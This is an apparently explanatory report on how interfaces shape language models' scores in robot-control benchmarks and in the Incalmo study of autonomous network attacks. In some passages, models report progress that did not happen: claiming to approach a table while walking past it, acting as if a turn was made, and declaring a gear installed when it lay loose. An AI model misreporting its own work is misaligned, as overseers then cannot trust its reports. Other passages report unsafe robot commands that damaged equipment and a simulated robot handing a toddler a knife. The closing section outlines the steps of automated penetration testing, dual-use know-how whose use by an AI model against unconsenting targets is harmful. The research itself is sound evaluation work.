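Adding visual information to the images mostly did not help. A depth map, which uses color to show how far away everything is, made little difference with the arm and slightly worsened the stronger models' navigation. Colored outlines around objects also made little difference. A view of the dog from behind raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

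The depth map contains much of the information that the cursor gives, but spread over a whole image. The models could use a distance when they queried a single point, but had trouble reading it from colors. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly need better orientation, not another view of the scene.

Of the two successful aids, the compass would be easier to give a real robot, because it is a cheap sensor. The simulator's cursor identifies objects and measures distances without having to recognize anything. A real robot would need a depth camera and object-recognition software to do the same, and both make mistakes. The compass results should therefore carry over to a real robot better than the 32% result.

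Another experiment replaced the images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. This raised the scores of older Claude models but slightly lowered those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### The robot dog in the office

Berman and colleagues also let models steer a real Go2 around an office. They ran too few trials to give success rates, but the failures resembled those in the simulator.

In one test, the robot dog started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away from it, and had to come within a meter of the table. Models generally turned until the table came into view and then walked towards it, but many stopped too early. Older models sometimes walked past the table while claiming to get closer. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot.

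A harder test was to walk one loop around the office corridors using only the camera. No model completed it, whatever harness or extra help it had. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, while others acted as if they had made the turn when they hadn't.

The visual aids could mislead a model as well as help it. In one run, Opus 4.6 used crosshairs drawn on the image to notice that it was walking down a hallway at an angle, and corrected its course. In another, it saw a trash can to the left of the crosshairs and decided that the path was clear. The can was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters.

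A pretrained walking policy was not enough to make these models autonomous in an ordinary office, but a person can supply the missing perception. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise worked with a robot dog, one with help from Claude Opus 4.1 and the other with only the internet. The team with Claude got more done and worked faster.

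### Underestimated alone, overestimated in company

Berman and colleagues concluded from these tests that evaluating a model in isolation understates what it can do inside a robotic system. They also want evaluations to treat a model's level of access as a central part of the system, because a small change in tools can greatly change what the model can do.

The navigation results support the paper's conclusion well. Models that could barely keep a robot dog upright could walk it to a target once they had a ready-made walking policy. The cursor results also support the conclusion, but only to the extent that a real robot could have such a cursor.

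The familiar kitchen tasks provide weaker support. The combined system did much better than the language model alone, but MolmoAct alone did better still, so adding the language model lowered the success rate. Crediting the language model with the combined score would be the mistake that worries critics of high-level interfaces. A language model might still add something that these tasks don't measure, such as choosing the goal or stringing many tasks together. The three new tasks provide only tentative evidence that it does.

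Reporting the pretrained policy's own score next to the other two avoids both errors. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a language model is using a controller well or interfering with it.

Readers can also misread a low score as a sign that a robot is safe. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five recent Claude models on everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often it would happen in a real home. A model that perceives a room poorly is less able to carry out a harmful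 plan, but it is more likely to hurt someone by accident.

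## CaP-Bench: robot programming as ready-made functions are removed

The interfaces in Embody differ in several ways at once, so its results don't show which kinds of help a model depends on most. CaP-Bench examines this more closely by removing the help in stages while keeping the tasks the same. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it in *CaP-X* to test twelve language models on simulated robot arms. The models wrote programs to control the arms, whereas some models in Embody sent continuous motion commands.

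### Robot control by program

In robotics, a policy is whatever decides the robot's next movement. In code-as-policy, a language model writes the policy as a program. The approach takes its name from *Code as Policies* (2022), a paper from Google's robotics team. In the paper's system, a person typed an instruction, and the model replied with Python code that called perception functions, such as an object detector, and motion functions, such as one that moved the hand to a point. The prompt contained example instructions with programs for the model to imitate. If the model's program called a function that didn't exist, the system had the model write that function too.

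The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts this approach with choosing from predefined skills. In the early systems of 2022 and 2023, the two often differed little, because people had written functions for the tasks at hand. For example, a model could complete a block-stacking task with a single call to `stack_objs_in_order()`. Such a success leaves it unclear whether the model or the engineer solved the task, as Fu (2026) points out in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*.

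### Four amounts of help

In the first four tiers of CaP-Bench, the model writes a single program and can't revise it after seeing what happens:

| Tier | Functions | Information about objects | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera and depth images | No |
| S3 | Primitives | Estimated from camera and depth images | Yes |
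| S4 | Primitives | Estimated from camera and depth images | No |

The high-level functions handle tasks such as finding a good way to grasp a named object. The primitives are the separate tools people used to build those functions. They include a network that proposes grasps, a model that traces objects' outlines (SAM 3), and an inverse-kinematics solver, which calculates the joint angles that put the hand in a given position.

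S1 uses privileged state to separate mistakes in the program from mistakes in perception. In the code that Fu and colleagues released, a run with privileged state needs only the inverse-kinematics solver, not the recognition or grasping networks. If a model does well in S1 and badly in S2, its programs are probably sound and the perception software is causing the failures.

The step from S2 to S3 is harder to interpret because it removes the high-level functions and also adds usage examples. The examples helped almost every model, so the drop in success between these two tiers probably understates how much the models relied on the functions.

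### Lifting the red cube

With high-level functions, Gemini 3 Pro's program for lifting a red cube needs only a few calls. It gets a suitable grasp for the "red cube", opens the gripper, moves to the grasp from ten centimeters above, closes the gripper, and raises the hand twenty centimeters.

With primitives, the request for a grasp alone turns into more than a dozen lines of code:

1. Get the color image, the depth image and the camera's position.
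2. Have SAM 3 outline everything that matches "red cube", and keep the most confident match.
3. Send that outline and the depth image to the grasp planner, and keep the grasp with the highest score.
4. Convert the grasp from the camera's coordinates to the room's coordinates.
5. Split the result into a position and an orientation, and write the orientation in the format that the solver expects.

The model also has to replace each call that moves the hand with two calls, one to calculate the joint angles and one to move the joints.

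This extra work is mainly geometry and bookkeeping, even though most people would describe the task as picking up a cube. A model that fails here may still understand that it has to grasp the cube before lifting it.

### Results with one program

The seven tasks were lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, rearranging a stack, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each model had 100 trials on each task in each tier. The models almost never checked how the cubes were stacked before rearranging them, so Fu and colleagues ran that task only in the tiers that allow several programs.

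Average success across the models rose with each step from S4 to S1. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, even the strongest models failed most of the tasks without high-level functions. The scores themselves are probably out of date, because the newest models in the study date from late 2025 and newer models generally did better than older ones.

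Programs written by people succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched this in a single attempt. The comparison favors the people, though, because they could test and correct their programs until they worked reliably. Seven of the paper's authors wrote these programs, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots. The work took a few hours for lifting or stacking cubes, and two to three weeks each for peg insertion and the two-arm handover.

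The human programs are still a useful check on the interface. They used the same functions as the models in each tier, so the primitives must be good enough for most of this work. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of desktop commands, by contrast, many failures came from missing or broken commands.

### Programs that ran and still failed

A program can fail because it crashes, or because it runs to the end and leaves the cube on the table. The success rate is the product of two numbers:

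success = (share of programs that run) × (share of those that complete the task)

Fu and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. Fewer programs ran without errors in S3 and S4, but this explains only part of the drop in success. Crashes mainly affected the open models, so the researchers added the usage examples.

The other failures are harder to spot. For example, programs often describe an orientation with four numbers, but the solver in CaP-Bench and a common Python library put those numbers in different orders. A program that mixes up the two orders can run without an error message and point the gripper in the wrong direction.

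Sometimes a correct program fails because of the tools it uses. In a later test, SAM 3 often outlined a can of tomato sauce when the program used it to find alphabet soup. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and other inputs, describes the mismatch between exact code and messy physical movement as the central bottleneck for this kind of robot control.

Even with high-level functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, stacked the cubes in only 4% of trials. In one of its programs, the robot moved its gripper to the top of the green cube and opened the gripper without first picking up the red cube.

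Fu and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for programs that worked in the simulator. They trained it with exact object positions, because otherwise a perception error could make a correct program fail and teach the model the wrong lesson. They tested it without exact positions:

| Test | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
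| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The privileged state is no reason to discount these scores, since the model didn't have it during the test. But the model had the high-level functions in training and in every test, so we can't tell from the results whether the trained model could work with only primitives.

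### Several programs with feedback

Tiers M1 to M4 let the model write another program after seeing the result of the last one. The simulator never resets during a trial, so if the model knocks over a cube, its later programs have to account for that.

In M1, the model gets back any error messages and any text its program printed. Models used this to check their work, for instance by adding lines that printed a cube's estimated height to see whether they had lifted it. Most models did better in M1 than in S2, which has the same functions but allows only one program.

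M2 adds a camera image after each program, which made the results worse than in M1. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely see code and pictures of its physical effects together in training. In M3, a separate vision model (Gemini 3 Pro) instead describes the scene in words and, after each program, reports what has changed and whether the task looks finished. This worked better than M1 or M2.

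M1 to M3 include high-level functions. M4 combines the written descriptions with primitives and usage examples. Gemini 3 Pro did better in M4 than when it wrote a single program using high-level functions, and about as well as it did in M3. So once this model had good feedback, removing the high-level functions reduced its performance little or not at all.

Models may therefore depend less on functions made by people than a large gap between S2 and S4 would suggest. The gap may mostly reflect how hard it is to write forty lines of geometry without testing them, which human programmers rarely have to do. But the evidence for M4 comes from one model, and M3 had no usage examples. Feedback also takes time. Gemini took an average of 20 seconds to stack cubes in S2 and 114 seconds in M3.

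The written descriptions are also substantial help, even though M4 counts as a low-level tier. In one demonstration on a real arm, the instruction was to put a blue cube on a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube above it and a green cube on top. The vision model's description of the tower included most of the plan: the robot would probably have to remove the green cube, move the yellow one, and then put the blue one on top of it.

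In that demonstration, Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the description and the program, so it seems fair to credit Gemini with the plan. The same reasoning applied to the second copy of Gemini that worked out routes in Pokémon. It doesn't apply to a model that can't process images, so part of such a model's score in M3 is due to Gemini.

### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues combined the methods that worked best into CaP-Agent0, an agent that uses only primitives and needs no extra training. It gets the written descriptions and a small library of functions taken from earlier successful programs. For each attempt, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each write three candidate programs, and a model merges the nine into one.

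| Task | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Rearrange a stack | 89% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% |
| Pass from arm to arm | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |
| Average | 68.3% |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. It could try again after a failed grasp, while each human program ran only once, which probably explains much of its lead on the tasks where it did better. Its average was still 20 points below that of the human programs. The two tasks where it did worst had taken the human programmers weeks. Fu and colleagues note that programs remain unreliable for tasks like insertion, which need constant adjustment while the parts are touching. They suggest leaving such movements to a VLA.

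CaP-Agent0 did much worse on LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of the LIBERO kitchen tasks. Across three groups of ten tasks, its average success rate was 12% to 26% when objects had swapped places, compared with 17% to 38% for the VLA π0.5. When the instruction had changed, CaP-Agent0 averaged 14% to 18% and π0.5 at most 1%. CaP-Agent0 clearly copes better with new instructions, but it still failed on them more than four times out of five.

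CaP-Agent0 did better on two tasks with a simulated humanoid on wheels, each tested in 25 trials. It picked up a radio in 56% of trials and a soda can in 72%, while the human-written programs succeeded in 36% and 72%. Single programs that a model wrote with primitives succeeded in 24% and 32%.

### Credit for functions the agent wrote

In principle, an agent like CaP-Agent0 should get credit for the library functions it wrote itself. A programmer who saves a useful function and reuses it the next day hasn't had outside help, and Voyager similarly saved and reused its own code in Minecraft.

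But Fu and colleagues built CaP-Agent0's library from the successful S3 programs of all twelve models, so it's a stretch to say that the agent wrote it. They extracted the functions with a script and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the logic that kept recurring. A weak model with this library would be using code written by stronger ones. The process also relied on the simulator to identify which programs had succeeded, and a robot in someone's home would have no such check. Finally, the researchers tested the agent on the same benchmark tasks that the programs came from.

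The overlap probably did little to inflate the scores here. Eight of the library's nine functions do standard geometry that any robotics textbook explains, such as turning a depth image into points in space. The ninth does contain some strategy, because it gives priority to grasps from directly above, which suit objects on an open table. But none of the nine is nearly as specific to a task as the AnyAct function that turns a column of birthdays into ages.

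As with the desktop skill library, a stricter test would build the library on one set of tasks and test it on another. It would also require a single model to write the whole library without being told which attempts succeeded. If the library still helped, there would be little reason to exclude it from an estimate of the model's ability, as long as the time spent building it also counted. The LIBERO-PRO and humanoid results come from new tasks, but they don't separate the library's effect from the effects of the written descriptions and the nine candidates.

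### Should primitives be the main test?

Fu and colleagues recommend judging general-purpose coding agents mainly on how well they do with primitives. They argue that success with high-level functions may come from the people who designed the functions. High-level functions also limit what an agent can do. In the spill task, one agent with primitives wrote a program that used a vision network to point at the "brown spill" and SAM 3 to outline whatever was at that point. If this failed, the program would search for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". An agent limited to a fixed "find object" function can't write a fallback like that.

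The recommendation makes sense for comparing models as robot programmers. However, the primitives also perform much of the task, and Fu and colleagues had to decide which ones to allow. They chose tools that human developers already use to control robots, such as inverse-kinematics solvers.

It is hard to object to giving the model a solver that finds the joint angles. Once the program has decided where the robot's hand should go, finding those angles is a calculation, and requiring the model to do it would mostly test its arithmetic. The solver needs no information that a real robot lacks, and it doesn't choose the goal.

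Segmentation and grasp planning are different because they involve judgment. SAM 3 identifies which pixels belong to the red cube, and the grasp planner works out where the fingers could go. In S3 and S4, the model doesn't see the scene before it writes its program, so language models that can't process images were able to take part. A high score in these tiers is good evidence that a model can write programs for a robot, but very little evidence that it can see or work out how to grasp objects.

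A low score can also reflect the tools rather than the model. When SAM 3 confuses two cans, the model fails the trial, even though a better segmentation network would have fixed the problem. Scores with primitives will therefore rise as the tools improve, just as scores with high-level functions rise when those functions improve.

Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. Anyone with a robot arm and a graphics processor can download similar tools, so a test with primitives helps estimate what a model could do for a competent hobbyist. A company that deploys a thousand robots will also write high-level functions for them, so S2 gives a better estimate of what a model could do there. Even Fu and colleagues used functions above the level of their primitives in some of their demonstrations. On a real humanoid, for example, CaP-Agent0 had one function that moved the hand to a given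 position and another that drove the robot forward by a meter.

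## EBench and WorldLeague: frontier models commanding robots in late 2026

The models in CaP-Bench controlled robots by writing programs. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could steer a simulated robot itself, one short movement at a time, and do about as well as networks trained on the same tasks. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the model both alone and with a pretrained policy it could call on.

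### EBench with and without a pretrained policy

In EBench, a simulated robot with two arms on a movable base attempts 26 tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl, loading a dishwasher and tightening a nut. The researchers ran 510 episodes in each setting. Astra received color images from three cameras and readings of the robot's own state, such as the positions of its hands, but no depth measurements or object coordinates.

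Under direct control, Astra sent target positions for the hands and the base. In the other setting, it could also let a pretrained policy control the robot for up to ten seconds of simulated time, then take back control. The two policies were the VLA π0.5 and InternW0-Δ, a world-action model (a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change). Both had trained on EBench's demonstrations.

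| Tasks | Astra, direct control | π0.5 alone | Astra with π0.5 | InternW0-Δ alone | Astra with InternW0-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 46.7% | 41.4% | 53.0% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 11 short | 73.2% | 52.3% | 70.5% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 long | 27.3% | 33.4% | 40.2% | 42.0% | 40.4% |
| 4 high-precision | 11.3% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Each combination did better overall than either of its parts. Embody's language models, by contrast, had to approve every movement and made their VLA worse on familiar tasks. Astra is a much stronger model than those, and it could choose when to hand over control.

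The improvement with π0.5 is less certain than the one with InternW0-Δ. When Yao and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks as well as chance, the plausible range for π0.5 was from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 15.6. Two tasks also had a shorter step limit under direct control, but this accounts for less than a point of the difference.

The combinations could have done better still. Picking whichever of Astra or the policy did better alone on each task would have given 56.2% with π0.5 and 60.8% with InternW0-Δ. Astra didn't adjust much to the policy's weaknesses. On seven tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded at most 10% of the time, Astra still let it control the robot for 60% of the steps on average. Astra also couldn't tell the policy which part of the task to do next, because the policy always received the original instruction. After taking back control, Astra often moved one arm without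 commanding the other to keep its grip.

On a long task called Shop, InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of episodes alone and 5% with Astra. The policy needs more than 80% of the allowed steps even when it succeeds, so there was little time to recover from a dropped object.

### Long tasks and precise contact

Most of the short tasks consist of finding an object, driving up to it and carrying it somewhere. Astra was especially good at choosing the right object. It found a bookmark on a cluttered desk and placed it on an open book in 90% of episodes, compared with 55% for the best of eight pretrained policies.

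Astra often completed most of a long task and then ran out of steps. On a task that requires moving three detergent bottles, it earned 80% of the partial credit on average but finished only 55% of episodes. In 19 of the 20 episodes, it knocked over or dropped a bottle and had to use time picking it up.

On the high-precision tasks, Astra failed at a different point. It got a peg into a hole in 20% of episodes and tightened a nut in 10%. In every failed episode of these two tasks, it brought the part to the right place but failed at the final insertion or threading.

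One reason is that Astra had to judge heights and clearances from flat images, without force readings to show when parts touched. Another is that it received new images only after each command finished, and a typical command lasted 1.6 seconds. If a peg caught on the rim of a hole, Astra couldn't detect it until the movement ended.

The pretrained policies receive new images more often, once a second for π0.5 and three times a second for InternW0-Δ, and they have learned contact movements from demonstrations. But they use the same kind of images, also without force readings, and fail at most of these tasks too. Even OpenWAM-α, the best of the eight policies overall, succeeded in only 32.5% of the high-precision episodes. Handing over control therefore gives the hardest step to a component that usually can't do it either. In the combined runs, pegs slipped or Astra released them too early,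 and Astra sometimes declared a gear installed when it was lying loose on the board.

The combined scores on these tasks are lower than those of the policies alone, but each setting had only 80 high-precision episodes. The difference between 7.5% and 17.5% is eight episodes, so the exact order could be due to chance. Better perception alone may not solve the problem, since even exact object positions helped little with tight fits in the *Embodied First Exam*.

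### What "direct control" still included

Yao and colleagues write that direct control isolates the model's own ability to manipulate objects. It does exclude pretrained policies, but Astra still had a good deal of help:

- Software turned its target positions into motion, calculating how each joint had to move and filling in the path.
- Astra got one annotated demonstration per task. A separate copy of Astra had studied a recording from the training set and written up the steps, with 10 to 18 images and the robot's recorded positions.
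- The prompt contained grasping routines, such as closing the gripper while the hand is still, lifting the object by one centimeter and checking that it moves with the hand.
- The simulator waited while Astra was thinking, with no limit on time, text or the number of commands.

The researchers measured the effect of the demonstration on two tasks. On a frame-placing task, it raised successes from 1 to 13 out of 20 because it showed how to divide the work between the two arms. On the gear task, Astra succeeded 3 times out of 20 with or without the demonstration. With it, Astra brought the gear to the right place but still couldn't seat it, so the demonstration doesn't seem to have supplied any useful precision.

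In 31 of the 510 episodes, the demonstration came from the same scene used in the test, which is too few to explain much of the overall result. The competing policies had also trained on 6,600 demonstrations of these tasks, so one per task hardly gave Astra an unfair advantage. But Astra would probably score below 46.7% on unfamiliar tasks, unless they were simple. For example, Astra succeeded without a demonstration in all ten attempts to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same book, a combination outside the benchmark, while π0.5 and OpenWAM-α failed all of their attempts.

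### One phrase for several interface levels

"Direct control" in Embody could mean motor torques or small hand movements, while in EBench it means naming a position that the hand may take a second or two to reach. We therefore can't measure progress by comparing EBench's 46.7% with the 5.5% that Embody's best model scored on kitchen tasks in July. The robots, tasks and demonstrations also differed.

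RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, makes the problem easier to see because two teams tested the same model on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, define "LLM as policy" by two rules: no learned policy stands between the language model and the robot, and nobody has fine-tuned the model for the job. Software may still calculate joint movements. The other study is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). All of the following results for GPT-6 Astra seem to satisfy both rules:

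| What Astra commanded or received | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | 9.7% |
| Hand positions | 15.6% |
| Directions and distances for the hand | 18.1% |
| Hand positions, with a written description of each task | 22.5% |
| Notes and code prepared from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Notes and code, with up to ten times the usual steps | 81.9% |

The 22.5% figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from the second study. The extra steps in the last row continued the same attempt without a reset, so Astra had to deal with anything it had knocked over. Knowing only that Astra "controlled the robot directly" would not let a reader predict the result, even roughly.

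Even "with a demonstration" is too vague to describe a test condition, because it can cover very different kinds of help. In a matched test on 340 task layouts, Zhang and colleagues added one demonstration from a different layout of the same task. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. In the second study, Astra examined the available training demonstrations before the test and wrote its own guidance, reference motions and programs. This preparation helped considerably.

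GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of Zhang and colleagues' trials using the same interface as Astra, so nearly all of Astra's 22.5% success rate depends on abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks. Testing a weaker model through the same interface is a simple check that other benchmarks could include.

Astra also had a higher average than all 40 pretrained policies on the public leaderboard, although the policies had not received the written task descriptions. Its weaknesses were much the same as in EBench. It succeeded in 4.0% of the precision tasks, compared with 20.4% for the best policy.

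The second study also paired Astra with a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo, which scored 6.9% alone. The pair scored 5.8% when Astra only set subgoals for the policy to carry out. It scored 25.8% when Astra reviewed the policy's proposed movements four at a time, and a version that added demonstrations reached 54.2%. Setting subgoals, the highest interface level in these tests, produced the lowest score. Delegating movement to a policy helps only if the policy is good enough or the model can correct it.

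### Real robots and a clock that keeps running

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports tests on eight real robot setups, without demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials at picking up and placing rigid objects, and in none of 11 at inserting a plug. These results agree well with the simulations. Astra also needed help from people on some setups. With one pair of robotic hands, it failed all three grasps on its own and succeeded in all three after people wrote grasping routines for it.

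Taking more steps is much less practical on real hardware. Motors overheated, and contact with a table triggered protective stops that usually ended the trial. Zhang and colleagues halted their own tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Some of this risk was visible in EBench, where Astra's commands in 31 direct-control episodes turned a wrist by at least 90 degrees in less than a second, which could damage a real motor.

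Thinking time is an even bigger problem. RoboDojo's usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, while Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. On a real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single manipulation trial took more than an hour.

The researchers built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model decides and acts. In one episode, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg set, and by then the egg had charred. The researchers ran only a few episodes and report no success rate.

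### WorldLeague

Time also keeps passing in WorldLeague, a benchmark of 60 simulated robot tasks from November 2026. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tests 13 systems on it: eight language models that can process images, three VLAs and two world-action models. In one task, the robot has to visit six rooms in a given order and collect items on a tray. In another, it has to turn a cutting board to fit it into a narrow slot.

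Claude Fable 5.2 did best, achieving 13 of the 60 goals, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with nine and GPT-6 Astra with eight. One of the 60 goals was already met when the task began, and all eight language models passed by not undoing it. Excluding that task, Fable achieved 12 goals, Sol eight and Astra seven. On 27 of the remaining 59 tasks, no system earned any credit.

The language models used what Zhou, Li and Wang call a decision-preserving interface. The model chooses a movement and its size, such as raising the robot's trunk by ten centimeters. A controller carries out the movement and reports whether it finished or why it stopped. The model still decides where to grasp, how far to move, when to let go and what to do after a failed movement, because the interface is meant to leave it every decision that determines the outcome.

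Where that line falls is debatable. The software also assists with grasping and releasing, so the model probably needs less precision there than in EBench. This help makes little difference for a cup on an open table, but it matters more for a peg in a tight hole, where the last few millimeters are most of the task.

A small experiment suggests that a higher interface level would not necessarily have raised the scores. The researchers gave Sol additional commands that grasp or place a named object, and ran three tasks once each. Sol did no better on two and failed the third, which it had completed with movement commands alone. The new commands controlled the hand's movement, but Sol still had to bring the robot close enough, and 30 of its 52 attempts to grasp a named object were aimed at objects out of reach.

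The ranking is not a fair comparison between language models and pretrained policies. The language models all controlled the same type of robot through the interface described above. The policies used their own low-level controls on two other types of robot and had different limits on how long they could act. The best policies achieved three of 59 goals. One of them was a version of π0.5, which scored 41.4% on EBench after training on demonstrations of EBench's tasks. Its poor result here may mostly reflect unfamiliar tasks.

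Comparing Fable, Sol and Astra is more reasonable, since they shared a robot and an interface. But each model attempted each task only once. When the whole benchmark was repeated with Sol, its score changed on 11 of the 60 tasks, although its average stayed almost the same. Fable's four-goal lead over Sol could therefore be partly luck.

### Correct answers without physical progress

After each episode, the language models answered questions about the scene and what had happened in it. They answered every question correctly for 347 of 480 episodes. In 249 of those 347 episodes (72%), the model had made no scored physical progress.

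Many of the questions were about how the episode had ended, and a model can answer those correctly by describing its own failure. Correct answers therefore don't necessarily show that the models knew what to do and lacked only the motor skills to do it. In one task, Sol had to test how several objects behaved on a ramp. It completed no valid test, and when asked which object had completed one, it correctly answered that none had.

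Models did make somewhat more progress when they answered correctly. They made no progress in 88% of episodes where they got at least one answer wrong, compared with 72% of episodes where they got them all right. That may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

Questioning the model before it acts is a better test of whether it understands the scene. The researchers did this with Sol on 12 tasks. Sol answered correctly on six, then completed three of those and made no progress on the other three. It also completed two of the six tasks where its answer was wrong. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

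According to the movement records, a model called Jev completed 95% of the movements it started, but the only goal it achieved had already been met at the start. Sol completed only 71% of its movements but achieved nine goals. Jev therefore scored low mainly because it chose movements that didn't lead to the goal, not because its movements failed.

Judging by the questions alone, nobody would have noticed. Jev averaged 73.2% on them and Fable 73.6%.

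## Incalmo: network attack tests with and without a translation layer

The interface can greatly affect a model's results even when the model works entirely in text, as it does when attacking a computer network. In tests from 2025, a language model failed on nearly every simulated company network when it typed its own commands, but succeeded on most of them when it only had to name the next step.

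The tests imitate the work of red teams, security experts who attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work on their own. One of the researchers was at Anthropic, and the rest were at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Forty networks and two interfaces

The benchmark, MHBench, consists of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Each network has between 2 and 48 targets, which are either data files to copy out or important machines to take control of. In most networks, the model has to get into one machine first and work inward from there.

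In the shell version, the model types commands on an attacker's computer and reads the output. Singer and colleagues tried several shell-based systems on ten of the networks and kept the best one for the full comparison. That system used Claude Sonnet 4 and a prompt they had written with an expert at a leading AI company.

In the other version, Sonnet 4 names high-level steps, and software called Incalmo turns each one into commands. The five kinds of step are scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. The model can combine them in short programs, for example to scan every known network.

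Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the shell, a gap of 85 percentage points.

"Success" is a generous measure here, because it means reaching at least one target in at least one of the five trials. A system that reached a target in only 10% of its trials would be expected to pass about 41% of the networks (1 − 0.9⁵). Singer and colleagues also report stricter measures:

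| Networks where the system reached | With Incalmo | With the shell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in any trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one target in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half the targets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every target, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

By the strictest of these measures, the gap is about 23 points instead of 85. The best measure depends on the question. The first row matters most to a company worried about attackers, because one stolen database may be bad enough. A company that wants to replace its red team needs a tool that finds nearly all the weaknesses, which Incalmo rarely did.

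Some of the remaining failures were in planning. In some trials, the model took a single target and stopped, although it could have asked Incalmo for more routes. On the three networks where it never succeeded, it seemed not to understand that a scan from inside a network can show different things than a scan from outside.

### What the layer supplied

To find out why the shell-based system did so badly, Singer and colleagues examined its logs from the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the commands it tried were irrelevant to the task, and it got many of the relevant ones wrong. One such error can ruin a whole attempt, because a model that fails to enter a machine cannot discover what lies behind it.

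Incalmo's first contribution was correct execution. Ordinary programs, with no language model in them, carried out the five kinds of step.

Incalmo also stored the machines, services and logins found so far in a database that the model could query. A shell-based agent has to find everything it has learned in its own growing transcript, which reached about 158,000 characters in one trial. Incalmo could also suggest routes to a target from machines the model already controlled. Suggesting routes is a form of planning help, so the layer did somewhat more than translate.

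Incalmo's third contribution was to keep a connection open to each machine already reached. The shell-based agent often repeated the original break-in to run another command on a machine, and this became less reliable with each additional machine in the chain.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the layer and tested ten models on ten networks. In one version, the models could still query the records and routes, but had 19 small ready-made commands instead of the five high-level steps. No model succeeded on any network. These commands closely matched the ones Incalmo used to carry out the steps, so the models must have had trouble choosing and combining small steps, not just writing correct commands. As in the NetHack results, the number of decisions a command replaced seemed to matter most. However, the models couldn't use any commands beyond these 19, which may have made this version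 harder in some ways than an ordinary shell. Sonnet 4 had succeeded on two of the same ten networks with the shell.

In another version, the models kept the high-level steps but could no longer query the records or the suggested routes. They succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. This drop probably understates how much the records mattered, since the programs that carried out the steps could still use the records.

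In a further experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned attacks on three networks, and copies of it replaced some or all of the five programs that carried out the steps, with at most ten interactions per step. The system failed on all three networks when copies replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when a copy replaced only the program for moving between machines. The copies showed promise at every kind of step except searching a machine for information. Failures in the separate parts probably compounded, as in the ten-action example at the start.

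### Small models with the layer

With Incalmo, each of the ten models, including small, cheap ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. The best large model using the shell succeeded on two.

The contrast was especially clear on a copy of the network of Equifax, an American credit agency from which hackers stole the personal data of a huge number of people in 2017. The copy has 50 machines, 48 of them databases. Haiku used Incalmo and took the data from all 48, while Sonnet 4 used the shell and took a single file.

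Singer and colleagues conclude that the interface mattered more than the size of the model. That is a fair reading of the results, but all ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's reasoning models are missing because their safeguards blocked the attacks. Comparing small and large models from one period also can't show how much better a new generation would do with the shell.

### How closely the tools fitted the test

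Judging the 37 successes requires knowing whether the researchers designed the tools to fit the test, as happened with some of the AnyAct functions for OSWorld.

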